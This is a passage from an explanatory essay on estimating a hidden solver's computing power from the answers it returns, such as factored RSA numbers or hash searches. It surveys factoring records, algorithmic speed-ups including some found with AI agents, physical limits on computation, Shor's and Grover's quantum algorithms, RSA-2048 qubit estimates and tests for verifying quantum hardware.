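But a better-informed observer would have made a much better estimate. Lehigh University's *Factoring method chronology* dates the first *subexponential* factoring method, one whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of digits, to 1975, two years before the challenge. Soon after the column appeared, RSA's inventors published a paper with a formula for the number of operations needed by a newer method, Richard Schroeppel's. For a 129-digit number, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 operations. The volunteers' 5,000 MIPS-years come to about 1.6 × 10^17 instructions, so the formula was within a factor of four. The close match was partly luck,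 because the formula left out one stage of the method and an unknown correction. Still, most of the gain of 10^19 was over a method that experts already knew how to beat.

Once the method is fixed, forecasts can be very good. Researchers used the computing needed to factor a 116-digit number with the quadratic sieve to predict that a 120-digit number would take 950 MIPS-years, and it took about 825. Scaling up from there gives 4,200 MIPS-years for RSA-129, which is at the low end of estimates of what it took. Even Rivest's forecast for LCS35, which was off by a factor of 10, was far closer than one off by a factor of 10^19.

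### The cost of one number

An observer's estimate of the computation needed to factor RSA-250, the 829-bit number whose factoring set a record in 2020, depends heavily on the method the observer assumes. The table below gives the *leading term* for each method's computation, which is the part of the formula that dominates for very large numbers. *N* is the number to be factored, ln is the natural logarithm, and exp(*x*) is 2.718… to the power *x*.

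| Method | Leading-term cost | Operations for RSA-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | √*N* | about 10^125 |
| Quadratic sieve | exp(√(ln *N* × ln ln *N*)) | about 10^26 |
| Number field sieve | exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)) | about 10^24 |

For RSA-250, ln *N* is about 574 and ln ln *N* is about 6.35. The quadratic sieve's exponent is √(574 × 6.35) ≈ 60.4, and exp(60.4) ≈ 1.7 × 10^26. The number field sieve's exponent is 1.923 × 8.31 × 3.43 ≈ 54.8, and exp(54.8) ≈ 6 × 10^23. This newer method also looks for matching squares, but it works in an extended number system where the numbers it tries to split into small primes are smaller, so more of them can be split.

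These formulas omit constant factors and the correction that shrinks only as *N* grows. Atkins and colleagues say that treating the leading term as an operation count "hardly makes sense". Schneier reports in *RSA-250 Factored* that the 2020 computation took 2,700 core-years on 2.1-gigahertz processors, with 2,450 for the search and 250 for combining the results. That is 1.8 × 10^20 clock ticks, about 3,600 times fewer than the leading term. A core can do several operations in one tick, so the true discrepancy is somewhat smaller. An observer who knew the team's exact method but took the formula literally would still have overestimated their hardware by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

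The formulas are more useful for comparing sizes and methods. RSA Laboratories (1999) lists 5,000 MIPS-years for RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve and 1,000 for RSA-130 with the number field sieve, so the newer method factored a slightly longer number with a fifth of the work. By the formulas, its advantage at 250 digits is about 270-fold. A bigger probe therefore widens the gap between the methods, as it does with adding up whole numbers.

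A solver may also use a worse method than the best known one. In *cuda-mpqs*, Heinrichs and Januszewski describe factoring the 512-bit RSA-155 in July 2026 with the old quadratic sieve, running on graphics processors. An observer who assumed the faster number field sieve would have inferred too little computing power, though the estimate would still be valid as a minimum.

### Newer records

RSA-250 was the largest RSA challenge number to have been factored until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that this took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000. Lu used the number field sieve, and AI coding agents helped adapt and tune the software. The leading-term formula implies that RSA-260 takes about 2.6 times the work of RSA-250, so the 2020 software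 would have needed roughly 7,000 core-years, compared with Lu's 13 GPU-years. Because a GPU is very different from a processor core, these two figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from software and how much from hardware. Lu estimates that the search stage was about ten times as efficient as the previous public state of the art.

The current record of 896 bits followed the same month. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) credits it to Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, who used the company's AI model Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips.

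The result that Anthropic released on 30 November concerns lattices, the many-dimensional grids behind some newer encryption. It doesn't confirm the rumours that an AI company could factor in polynomial time. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack doesn't affect RSA and would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the method is faster than the old ones only for keys much longer than any in use, and is dramatically slower at real sizes.

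A new theorem about factoring has a similar limitation. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes a method from Cogentic, a Google system of AI agents, with a claimed guarantee on its expected running time. The previous best guarantee, from 1992, was the quadratic sieve's formula in the table. The new one has the same form as the number field sieve's, but with 105 in place of 1.923. (The number field sieve itself has no such guarantee, because the analysis of its speed relies on unproved assumptions.) If we ignore the smaller terms, the new guarantee becomes better than the old one only when

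ln *N* > 105^6 × ln ln *N*,

which happens at about 18 trillion digits. At 250 digits it is worse than trial division.

### Other problems

Factoring is a biased example, because people remember RSA-129 for how wrong the estimate was. A fairer sample would consist of problems chosen without regard to how accurate their estimates were.

Linear programming finds the best plan subject to many simple constraints. Companies have relied on it for decades and kept their old test problems, so old and new methods can be compared. Robert Bixby, who developed some of the leading software, compared versions from 1988 to 2004 and found that better methods had made it about 3,300 times faster, and better machines another 1,600 times. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US president, popularized an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, in which a production-planning problem that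 would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. He attributed this 43-million-fold speed-up to a factor of about 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from methods. An observer who assumed the 2003 machine was still using the 1988 method would have overestimated its speed by a factor of 43,000.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, 2021) covers 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the methods for one problem. About half had improved little or not at all since the first method, while 14 per cent had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 45 per cent of the families had gained at least as much from better methods as from better hardware.

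The variation in improvement between problems matters more to the observer than the average. For many problems, the best known method is about as good as it was decades ago, sometimes because it already matches a proved minimum, while for a few it is vastly better. But the observer can't tell from a problem's family which group the problem will belong to in fifty years.

### Faster methods from AI systems

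AI systems have begun to find better algorithms themselves, although their measured gains are far smaller than those in the cases above. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, 2 per cent fewer than the 49 needed by the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent.

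People found a larger improvement in 2026. *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), in the Russian computing magazine Хакер, describes a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. The attack took 1,380 core-years for a 1,024-bit key. Factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years, about 360 to 720 times as much. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, in Tom's Hardware, gives operation counts that fall from 2^80 to 2^65, which would suggest a saving of about 33,000 times. These counts are therefore no more reliable as a guide to running time than the leading terms were.

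The attack needs a device that will apply the secret key to a huge number of values chosen by the attacker, and it doesn't produce the key's factors. It therefore wouldn't affect an observer who asked for the factors, but one who asked for a forged signature and assumed the solver had to factor the key first could misjudge the solver's computing power by a factor of several hundred.

DeepMind's agents then worked on signature forgery with researchers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, where the attack had originated. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), their announcement claimed a 1,600-fold improvement over the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys, but processor time in their test fell by a factor of 3.5.

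### Turning the record into an estimate

Suppose a solver factors a new 250-digit number, built like RSA-250, in 18 seconds. Factoring RSA-250 in 2020 took 1.8 × 10^20 clock ticks. If we count one operation per tick, the solver would need to run 10^19 operations a second using the best known method. If a better method reduces the work by an unknown factor *g*, the solver needs only 10^19/*g* operations a second.

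Now suppose the observer thinks that *g* is somewhere between 1 and 10^6, with each factor of ten equally likely. Then the minimum lies between 10^13 and 10^19 operations a second, again with each factor of ten equally likely. The middle value is 10^16. There is a 95 per cent chance that *g* is below 10^5.7, so the observer can be 95 per cent confident that the solver performs at least 2 × 10^13 operations a second. (The average of the possible minimums is 7 × 10^17, but it is a misleading figure, because the few cases with almost no gain dominate it.)

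This calculation leaves out anything the observer believed about the solver beforehand. A solver with 10^19 operations a second would succeed whatever *g* was. One with 10^14 would succeed only if *g* were at least 10^5, which has a probability of 1/6. In general, for a speed *r* between 10^13 and 10^19,

probability of success = (log₁₀ *r* − 13)/6.

Suppose the solver is running on either a single good graphics chip, at 10^14 operations a second, or a large data centre, at 10^19. An observer who first thought the two equally likely should, after seeing the answer, think the data centre six times as likely as the chip. An observer who had good reason to think the chip a thousand times more likely should still think it about 167 times more likely, and should conclude that the solver has a remarkable new method. Two people can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same factors, found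 in the same 18 seconds, without either making a mistake.

The minimum also depends heavily on the upper limit on *g*. If the observer allowed gains as large as the one for RSA-129, up to 10^19, and again treated each factor of ten as equally likely, the 95 per cent minimum would fall to about nine operations a second, which is too fast for a person with a pencil but possible for almost any electronic device.

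Sherry and Thompson's survey suggests a less even distribution. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of no gain, a 14 per cent chance of a transformative gain with no useful ceiling, and a 36 per cent chance of a gain between 1 and 10^6, spread evenly as before. The observer can then be 80 per cent confident of at least 10^14 operations a second, but can't be 95 per cent confident of any useful minimum. These odds probably overstate the solver's likely gain, since the survey measured progress from the first known method for each problem, while the observer starts from the best one after decades of work. Still, they show that the result depends mostly on how likely the observer thinks a very large gain is, and the record contains few examples of such gains.

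### What physics allows

Physics limits the other unknown, the solver's speed. A system with energy *E* can pass through at most 2*E*/(πħ) distinct states a second, where ħ is a very small constant from quantum mechanics. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used this limit to calculate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second if all its mass were available as energy.

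This is far above 10^19, so it doesn't narrow the estimate in the last example. It becomes useful when a probe is so large that the best known method would need impossible hardware. If that method implies 10^60 operations a second and the solver weighs a kilogram, the unknown gain must be at least 2 × 10^9. In a later paper, Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations since it began. Trial division on RSA-250 needs 10^125, so anyone who finds those factors by computation must have used a much better method, however much hardware they own.

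A tighter limit applies to ordinary computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Conventional hardware erases bits constantly. If each operation erases at least one, a one-megawatt machine can't exceed about 3 × 10^26 operations a second. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed this limit, but nobody has built a useful one at scale.

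Branwen recommended an 800-digit number for the DMT experiment. The leading term for the number field sieve gives about 2 × 10^39 operations to factor it. That formula was 3,600 times too high for RSA-250, so we divide by 3,600. To finish in ten minutes, the beings would then need about 10^33 operations a second. At the heat limit, this would take around 3 trillion watts, roughly as much electricity as the whole world uses. If a correct factor came back, we would more naturally suspect a better method, or a quantum computer running Shor's factoring algorithm, than a conventional machine on that scale. Beyond a certain size, then, solving a harder problem is mostly evidence about the method used.

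### Is human history a fair guide?

Where the proved minimum amount of computation for a problem is close to what the best known method needs, even a superintelligence could not make a large gain. Factoring also looks less open to surprise than it did in 1977. The number field sieve dates from around 1990, and in more than thirty years of public research nobody has replaced it for large numbers on ordinary computers. Most improvements since then have been in software and hardware, such as Lu's tenfold saving.

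A long period without progress can mean either that the method is nearly optimal or that people have run out of ideas, and it's hard to tell which. In 1976 the mathematician Richard Guy wrote that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored ordinary 80-digit numbers before the end of the century. By April 1991 a 100-digit number took only 7 MIPS-years. Guy knew the field well, but his forecast failed because of methods that didn't exist when he made it.

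As with Bitcoin mining, the record covers only the gains people found in the time they had. The improvement behind RSA-129 took a fairly small community 17 years. A superintelligence might do the equivalent of centuries of such work before the first probe arrives, and the recent theorems suggest that AI systems can already make progress on questions that had been stuck for decades. So far, AI systems' practical gains on well-studied problems have mostly been small. That is some evidence that large gains are hard to find, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would struggle to find them.

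History is therefore more useful for showing that large gains are possible than for setting an upper limit on them. For a human laboratory working on a problem that has resisted decades of serious effort, a range of 1 to 10^6 for the gain seems reasonable. For a superintelligence, the upper end of that range is close to a guess, and the observer should give some weight to gains well beyond it.

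## What quantum hardware changes

A quantum computer performs different elementary operations from an ordinary one, and for some problems it needs vastly fewer of them. The observer therefore also has to consider the type of computer, because the same factors of a large number could come from an enormous ordinary machine or a modest quantum one.

### Factoring by finding a period

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer. His method begins with ordinary number theory, which can be illustrated by factoring 21. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 21 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, which then repeat in the same order, so the *period* is 6. Because 2^6 leaves a remainder of 1, 2^6 − 1 is divisible by 21. It equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. The first bracket shares the factor 7 with 21 and the second shares the factor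 3, which gives the two prime factors of 21.

To factor a larger number *N*, the solver picks a number *a* at random, finds the period *r* of its powers, and looks for factors that *N* shares with *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1. Some choices of *a* fail, for example because *r* is odd, and the solver then tries another. An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the period. For a 250-digit number, the period can have nearly 250 digits, so listing the powers until they repeat would take far too long.

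*Some curious facts about quantum factoring* (Mermin, 2007) explains how a quantum computer finds the period. A group of *n* qubits can be in a combination of all the whole numbers from 0 to 2^*n* − 1. Each number has an *amplitude*, which behaves like an arrow with a length and a direction. Measuring the qubits gives just one of the numbers, with a probability equal to the square of its arrow's length.

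To factor 21, the solver needs nine qubits for the exponent *x*, because the number of possible values has to exceed 21² = 441, and the first power of two above that is 2^9 = 512. It puts the qubits into an equal combination of every *x* from 0 to 511. It then computes the remainder of 2^*x* when divided by 21 into a second group of qubits, which pairs every *x* with its remainder. If the solver now measures the second group and gets, say, 8, the first group keeps only the values of *x* that give 8. These are 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 507, a total of 85 numbers spaced six apart.

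The spacing is the period, but the solver can't read it directly. Measuring the first group would give one of the 85 numbers at random, and an ordinary computer could do as well by trying a random *x*. The solver also can't copy the qubits to measure them twice, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied.

Shor solved this by making the arrows interfere. The quantum Fourier transform gives each number *y* from 0 to 511 a new amplitude, which is the sum of 85 arrows, one for each remaining *x*. The arrow for *x* is rotated *x* × *y*/512 turns from a fixed direction. For *y* = 427, each arrow is 6 × 427/512 ≈ 5.004 turns further round than the last, so they all point in similar directions and add up. For *y* = 100, each is 1.17 turns further round, so they point all round the circle and nearly cancel.

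A measurement is therefore likely to give a number close to a multiple of 512/6. If it gives 427, the fraction 427/512 is about 0.834. The only fraction close enough with a denominator below 21 is 5/6, so the period is 6. If it gives 171, the nearest fraction is 1/3, which suggests a period of 3. The solver finds that 2³ doesn't leave a remainder of 1, so it tries doubling 3, which gives the correct period, 6. Mermin puts the chance of measuring the whole number nearest a useful multiple at just over 40 per cent, and counting the next few nearest results raises it to about 90 per cent.

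### One answer, two machines

The number of steps in the quantum part of Shor's algorithm grows as the cube of the bit length of *N*, the number being factored, according to *Success probability in Shor's Algorithm* (2025). For the 829-bit RSA-250, that is 829³, or about 6 × 10^8 gates. The leading term for the number field sieve is about 6 × 10^23 operations, 10^15 times as many.

The team that factored RSA-250 in 2020 used 3,600 times fewer clock ticks than that, so compared with their actual computation Shor's method needs about 3 × 10^11 times fewer steps. The cube formula seems to be much closer to the mark. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Craig Gidney of Google counts 1.1 billion of the most expensive gates for a 1,024-bit number and 6.5 billion for a 2,048-bit one, while the cubes are 1.07 billion and 8.6 billion. (Some of this agreement is luck, since a designer can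 use fewer gates by using more qubits.)

Suppose a superintelligence returns the factors of a new 829-bit number after a day. It would have needed about a million processor cores if it ran the 2020 team's software, or a quantum computer performing about 6,600 gates a second if it ran Shor's method. Both explanations fit the answer and the time, even though the quantum computer would be extremely slow by ordinary standards.

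### How large a quantum computer?

Qubits lose their state easily, so designers spread each *logical qubit* used by the program over many *physical qubits*, so that the machine can find and correct errors. Estimates of the machine needed to factor RSA-2048, the 617-digit challenge number, usually give the number of physical qubits and the time required.

In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. Gidney's 2025 design needs fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. It assumes that one gate in a thousand goes wrong, that each qubit connects only to its neighbours on a grid, and that a round of error correction takes a microsecond. The design needs far fewer qubits partly because the circuit works out remainders modulo some 20,000 small primes, one prime at a time, and adds up an approximate answer in a 33-qubit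 register instead of holding a 2,048-bit result. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware.

Several papers changed those assumptions in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent et al., 2026) uses error-correcting codes that pack logical qubits more densely but need connections between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu et al., 2026) uses single atoms that lasers can move. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi et al., 2026) uses a superconducting design in which one of the two main kinds of error becomes very rare.

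| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | grid | under 1 million | under a week |
| Webster and colleagues | long-range connections | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| Cain and colleagues | movable atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

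Cain and colleagues also describe machines with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but these would take years. Large atomic machines may have to consist of linked modules. Xue and Covey (2026) calculated in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* that linking modules would add only 16 per cent to the running time. Researchers are also still improving the circuit. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) reduced the number of resource-intensive gates from 6.5 billion to 2.55 billion by using about 400 more logical qubits.

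The smaller estimates require more capable hardware. Webster and colleagues' design connects each qubit to ten others, and *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that such a machine could be harder to build than a larger one with simpler wiring. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, finds the estimate plausible but shares this concern about the engineering. The cat-qubit design needs qubits that go about 100 years without an unwanted flip between 0 and 1. The longest average its developers have reported is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If each qubit flipped about once an hour, the design would need around 45,000 qubits.

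The unknown gain affects these estimates too. Between 2019 and 2026 the estimated number of qubits needed for the same factorisation fell by a factor of about 900, because people improved the circuits, error correction and qubit design. So even an observer who knew that the solver was a quantum computer couldn't work out its size from the factors. Knowing the elapsed time wouldn't be enough either, since Pappalardo and colleagues' machine could have 21,188 qubits and take eight days, or have 610,530 and take 75 minutes.

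### What exists so far

No public quantum computer comes close to any of these designs. An IBM team factored 15 with seven qubits in 2001, and a later experiment with photons factored 21, according to *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025). The number 21 has only five bits, whereas ordinary computers have factored the 862-bit RSA-260. In a post summarised in Hackaday's *Why Haven't Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026), Gidney calculated that the circuit used to factor 15 had 21 two-qubit gates and that a similar circuit to factor 21 would need about 2,405.

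The jump is so large because 15 is unusually easy to factor. Its prime factors, 3 and 5, are each one more than a power of two. Mermin shows that in such cases the period is also a power of two, so the final measurement gives an exact multiple and the solver needs fewer qubits. Even so, *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor* (2026) presents a run on 15, with six different choices of *a*, as an advance for superconducting hardware.

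Some experimenters have claimed to have factorised much larger numbers, but many used circuits with the answer already built in. Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked this in 2025 by "factorising" 15 and 21 with a dog that barked three times. An observer avoids the problem by choosing the primes and keeping them secret.

Errors are the main obstacle. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking in a memory test, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip. Gidney's design allows each logical qubit about one error in 10^15 rounds.

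Some theorists have doubted that a large quantum computer can ever work. Levin (2003), in *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, objected that the amplitudes in Shor's method are so small that the laws of quantum mechanics would have to hold to hundreds of decimal places, while no physical law has passed a test beyond about a dozen. He imagined progress stopping long before quantum computers could compete with a person using a pencil. Mermin once had a similar worry about the tiny rotations in the Fourier transform, but dropped it when he realised that errors of one part in 10,000 would only lower the chance of a useful result from a little over 40 per cent to a little under. Mermin seems right about the rotations, and the progress in error correction is encouraging, but quantum computers have so far genuinely factored only numbers that a person could factor by hand.

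If a known laboratory produces the factors of a 250-digit number in late 2026, an observer can treat it as very unlikely that the laboratory used Shor's method. The public record gives much less reason to rule out that method for a superintelligence of unknown origin.

### Searching for a hash

Shor's method works because the powers of a number repeat. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching a list with no pattern, but its speedup is far smaller.

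Suppose a solver is searching four items for one winner and can check whether a given item wins. The solver starts with an amplitude of ½ on each item. One step of Grover's method first reverses the sign of the winner's amplitude, which makes the average ¼. It then replaces each amplitude with twice the average minus its old value. The three losers get ½ − ½ = 0, and the winner gets ½ + ½ = 1, so a measurement is certain to find the winner. With a longer list of *N* items, the winner's amplitude grows a little at each step and gets close to 1 after about 0.79 × √*N* steps.

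To find an input whose hash begins with 80 zero bits, an ordinary solver needs about 2^80, or 1.2 × 10^24, trials. Grover's method reduces this to about 9 × 10^11. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in the 1990s that a quantum method that can only test items needs at least roughly the square root of the ordinary number of trials. Christof Zalka showed that a million quantum computers sharing a search finish only about a thousand times sooner than one, whereas a million ordinary computers finish a million times sooner.

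Grover's square-root speedup may not be enough to make a quantum computer competitive in practice. At the difficulty that Bitcoin reached on 27 November 2026, the network computes about 6 × 10^23 hashes for each block, which is equivalent to an 80-bit search every 20 minutes. Gidney's machine would perform about 15,000 Toffoli gates a second. It would need nearly two years to do the same search with Grover's algorithm even if each trial took only one of these gates, and a real hash takes many thousands of them.

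A quantum computer might factor with 10^11 times fewer steps than the best known classical method, and nobody can prove that it couldn't save more. A hash search is more useful to the observer, who can allow for quantum hardware by taking the square root of the classical number of trials. A success still shows that the solver made at least around 10^12 trials. As with scrypt, the proof of this limit treats the hash function as a black box, so it doesn't rule out a weakness in the real function.

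### Deutsch's challenge

The physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, has drawn a much bolder conclusion from a factored number. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he supposes that Shor's method has factored a number using about 10^500 times the computing resources that anyone can see. The visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so he asks, "where was the number factorized?" (quoted in the Stack Exchange question *Does Shor's algorithm imply the existence of the multiverse?*). He answers that the work took place in a vast number of parallel universes.

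Deutsch makes the same inference as an observer who estimates hardware from an answer. He assumes an operation count, sees that the visible machine couldn't have performed that many operations, and concludes that there must be more hardware somewhere.

Deutsch's figure of 10^500 far overestimates the work a classical computer would need. It is about the number of values of *x* in the first group of qubits when Shor's method factors a 250-digit number *N*, since *x* runs up to about *N*². But the 2020 team factored a 250-digit number on ordinary processors in about 10^20 clock ticks. Deutsch could repair the argument by choosing a longer number. At around 12,000 digits, the leading term for the number field sieve passes 10^120, Lloyd's limit on how many operations the visible universe can have performed since it began. Shor's method would need fewer than 10^14 gates to factor the same number.

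The Oxford physicist Andrew Steane objects to the way Deutsch counts. He argues in *A quantum computer only needs one universe* (2000) that the number of steps another method would have taken doesn't measure how much computation took place. For example, if you look for a name in an alphabetical list by opening it in the middle, you rule out half the names at once. Someone who only knew how to check names one by one might think you had checked half the list, when you had checked one name and used the list's order to rule out the rest of that half.

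Deutsch's side can point to the equation for Shor's method, in which the machine seems to compute the remainder for every *x* at once. Steane replies that notation can mislead. He imagines a row of compass needles in which north stands for 0 and east for 1. Turning every needle to the north-east takes one movement per needle, but in quantum notation the row then appears to store every possible string of 0s and 1s. He also notes that a measurement yields only one value of the function, and that the supposed parallel computations can't run independently. A quantum computer can't find a hash as easily as it finds a period, which it could do if the computations were independent.

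In *Better late than never*, Aaronson objects that Deutsch takes the difficulty of factoring for granted, since nobody has proved that an ordinary computer needs exponentially more time than a quantum one. If a fast classical method for factoring exists, the number could have been easy to factor, with no missing resources to explain. A proof that no such method exists would also prove that P and NP differ, because factors are easy to check.

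Aaronson grants Deutsch that a large working quantum computer would be dramatic evidence that quantum states really are exponentially bigger than anything in classical physics. But he doubts that "parallel universes" is a useful description, because the branches of a quantum computation have to interfere with one another to produce the answer, which makes them parts of a single system.

Given Steane's and Aaronson's objections, an observer can't conclude from a huge classical operation count that the solver performed that many operations, even when no classical machine could have found the answer by any known method.

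The count also depends on what we call an operation. Levin recalls Adi Shamir's 1979 proof that a machine could factor a number in polynomially many steps if every addition and multiplication counted as one step, however long the numbers. But repeated squaring soon makes the numbers so long that a single multiplication takes an astronomical amount of work. People concluded that this was a bad way to count steps, not that factoring was easy.

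### Can factoring and hashing reveal a quantum solver?

An observer who can't identify the hardware from one answer could compare answers to different problems. Suppose a solver factors a new 617-digit number in a week. With the number field sieve, this would take about 4 × 10^31 operations, by an estimate scaled to match the 2020 factoring record. Finishing in a week would require about 7 × 10^25 operations a second. A classical machine that fast could complete an 80-bit hash search in about three minutes, even if each hash took 10,000 operations. If the solver tries its hardest and can't complete the search in a week, it probably didn't factor the number through classical speed alone.

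That leaves a quantum computer or a new classical method for factoring. Either would make factoring easy but help little with hashing, so comparing the two tasks can't show whether the solver has a quantum computer or a new method. Pappalardo and colleagues call a successful run of Shor's method at these sizes strong evidence of a quantum computer, because no known classical method could do it. But a superintelligence might have a classical method we don't know about.

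Timing can't distinguish a quantum computer from a classical one running an undiscovered method either. Doubling the length of the number from 829 to 1,658 bits multiplies the work in Shor's method by eight and the leading term for the number field sieve by about 200 million. An eightfold rise in running time would be strong evidence against the number field sieve, but an undiscovered classical method could also have a cubic running time.

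The observer can get somewhat better evidence by adding a third problem, breaking the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin. For a 256-bit key, the best known classical attack takes around 2^128 steps, roughly ten million times more than factoring a 617-digit number. Shor's method also works on these keys, and Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that their machine would need about an hour to break one, compared with three days to factor the number. A solver that breaks the key faster than it factors the number is behaving as a quantum computer should. A classical solver would need a breakthrough on both problems, or one new method that finds both kinds of period, to do the same. This result therefore makes the quantum explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

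### A test with two questions

In 2018, Zvika Brakerski, Paul Christiano, Urmila Mahadev, Umesh Vazirani and Thomas Vidick designed a test that a quantum computer can pass and, under one assumption, a feasible classical computer can't. In simplified form, the observer publishes two functions that have the same set of outputs. Every output *y* comes from exactly one input to the first function, *x*₀, and exactly one to the second, *x*₁. The functions are easy to compute, but only the observer has a secret key for finding both inputs from *y*.

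A quantum solver computes both functions on a combination of all inputs and measures the output, which gives some *y*. Its remaining qubits are then in an equal combination of *x*₀ and *x*₁, the two inputs that give *y*. The solver sends *y* to the observer, who makes one of two requests at random. The first is for either of those inputs. The second is for a clue about how they differ, made up of a string *d*, not all zeros, and a bit that shows whether *d* has a 1 in an even or odd number of the places where *x*₀ and *x*₁ differ. If *x*₀ is 1011 and *x*₁ is 0110, they differ in the first, second and fourth places. The string *d* = 1001 has a 1 in two of those places, so the correct bit is the one for even.

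The solver can answer the first question by measuring its qubits directly, or the second by making the two inputs interfere before it measures. Either measurement destroys the state, so the solver can't then answer the other question about the same *y*.

A classical solver can save its entire memory after it sends *y*, answer one question, restore the memory and answer the other. So if it could answer each question correctly every time, it could get both an input and a clue for the same *y*. Brakerski and colleagues proved that a feasible classical solver can get both at most about half the time unless it can also solve a lattice problem called *learning with errors*, a relative of parity learning in which some of the observer's sums are slightly wrong.

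This limits how well a classical solver can do. If it answers the two questions correctly with probabilities *p* and *q*, it gets both right with probability at least *p* + *q* − 1. This probability can't be much above ½, so the average of *p* and *q* can't be much above 75 per cent. Its chance of passing 100 rounds in a row is then about 3 × 10^−13, while a good quantum computer would pass nearly every round.

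The test assumes that lattice problems are hard, rather than that factoring is. Many cryptographers trust lattices more, because Shor's method doesn't work on them, and the lattice attack that Anthropic released in November 2026 is slower than the old ones at practical sizes. But a superintelligence with a fast classical method for learning with errors could find both inputs and pass as a quantum computer. The test also needs a large, reliable machine. A team ran small versions with trapped ions in 2023, but an ordinary computer could easily have broken the functions they used.

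### A puzzle made of hashes

In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a test that needs no secret key and no assumption about lattices. The observer specifies a family of curves and a list of *n* points. The solver must find a curve in the family whose height at every one of those points passes a hash test. For instance, the hash of each height might have to begin with a 1. Anyone can check the answer by computing *n* hashes.

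Each height passes half the time, so a random curve passes everywhere about once in 2^*n* tries. A classical solver can choose the first few heights so that they pass, but those heights determine the whole curve, so the rest pass only by chance. A quantum solver can prepare one combination of all the curves in the family and another of all the lists of heights that pass. It then uses interference to pick out the curves whose heights all pass. This works because the family forms an error-correcting code, which lets the solver untangle the two combinations.

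Yamakawa and Zhandry proved that a classical solver needs exponentially many hashes if the hash function behaves like a random oracle. Of the tests for quantum hardware, this one leaves a clever classical solver the fewest ways to pass. The solver would have to find a weakness in the hash function or be fast enough to compute exponentially many hashes, and the observer can guard against speed by increasing *n*. However, the test needs a large error-corrected quantum computer, and nobody has announced a run large enough to challenge an ordinary computer.

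### Ten thousand years

Existing quantum computers can do *random circuit sampling*. The observer, or usually the laboratory, picks a random sequence of gates. The machine runs the sequence many times and outputs the string of bits it measures each time. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and a good set of samples contains more of the likely ones.

In 2019 a team at Google took a million samples from a 53-qubit chip called Sycamore in 200 seconds. It estimated that Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years to do the same. Researchers at IBM calculated almost at once that Summit could do it in two and a half days by using its hard disks as extra memory, but they didn't run the simulation. Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang later produced about a million samples in 15 hours with 512 graphics processors. In 2024 Xian-He Zhao and colleagues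 used 1,432 graphics processors and finished about seven times faster than Sycamore.

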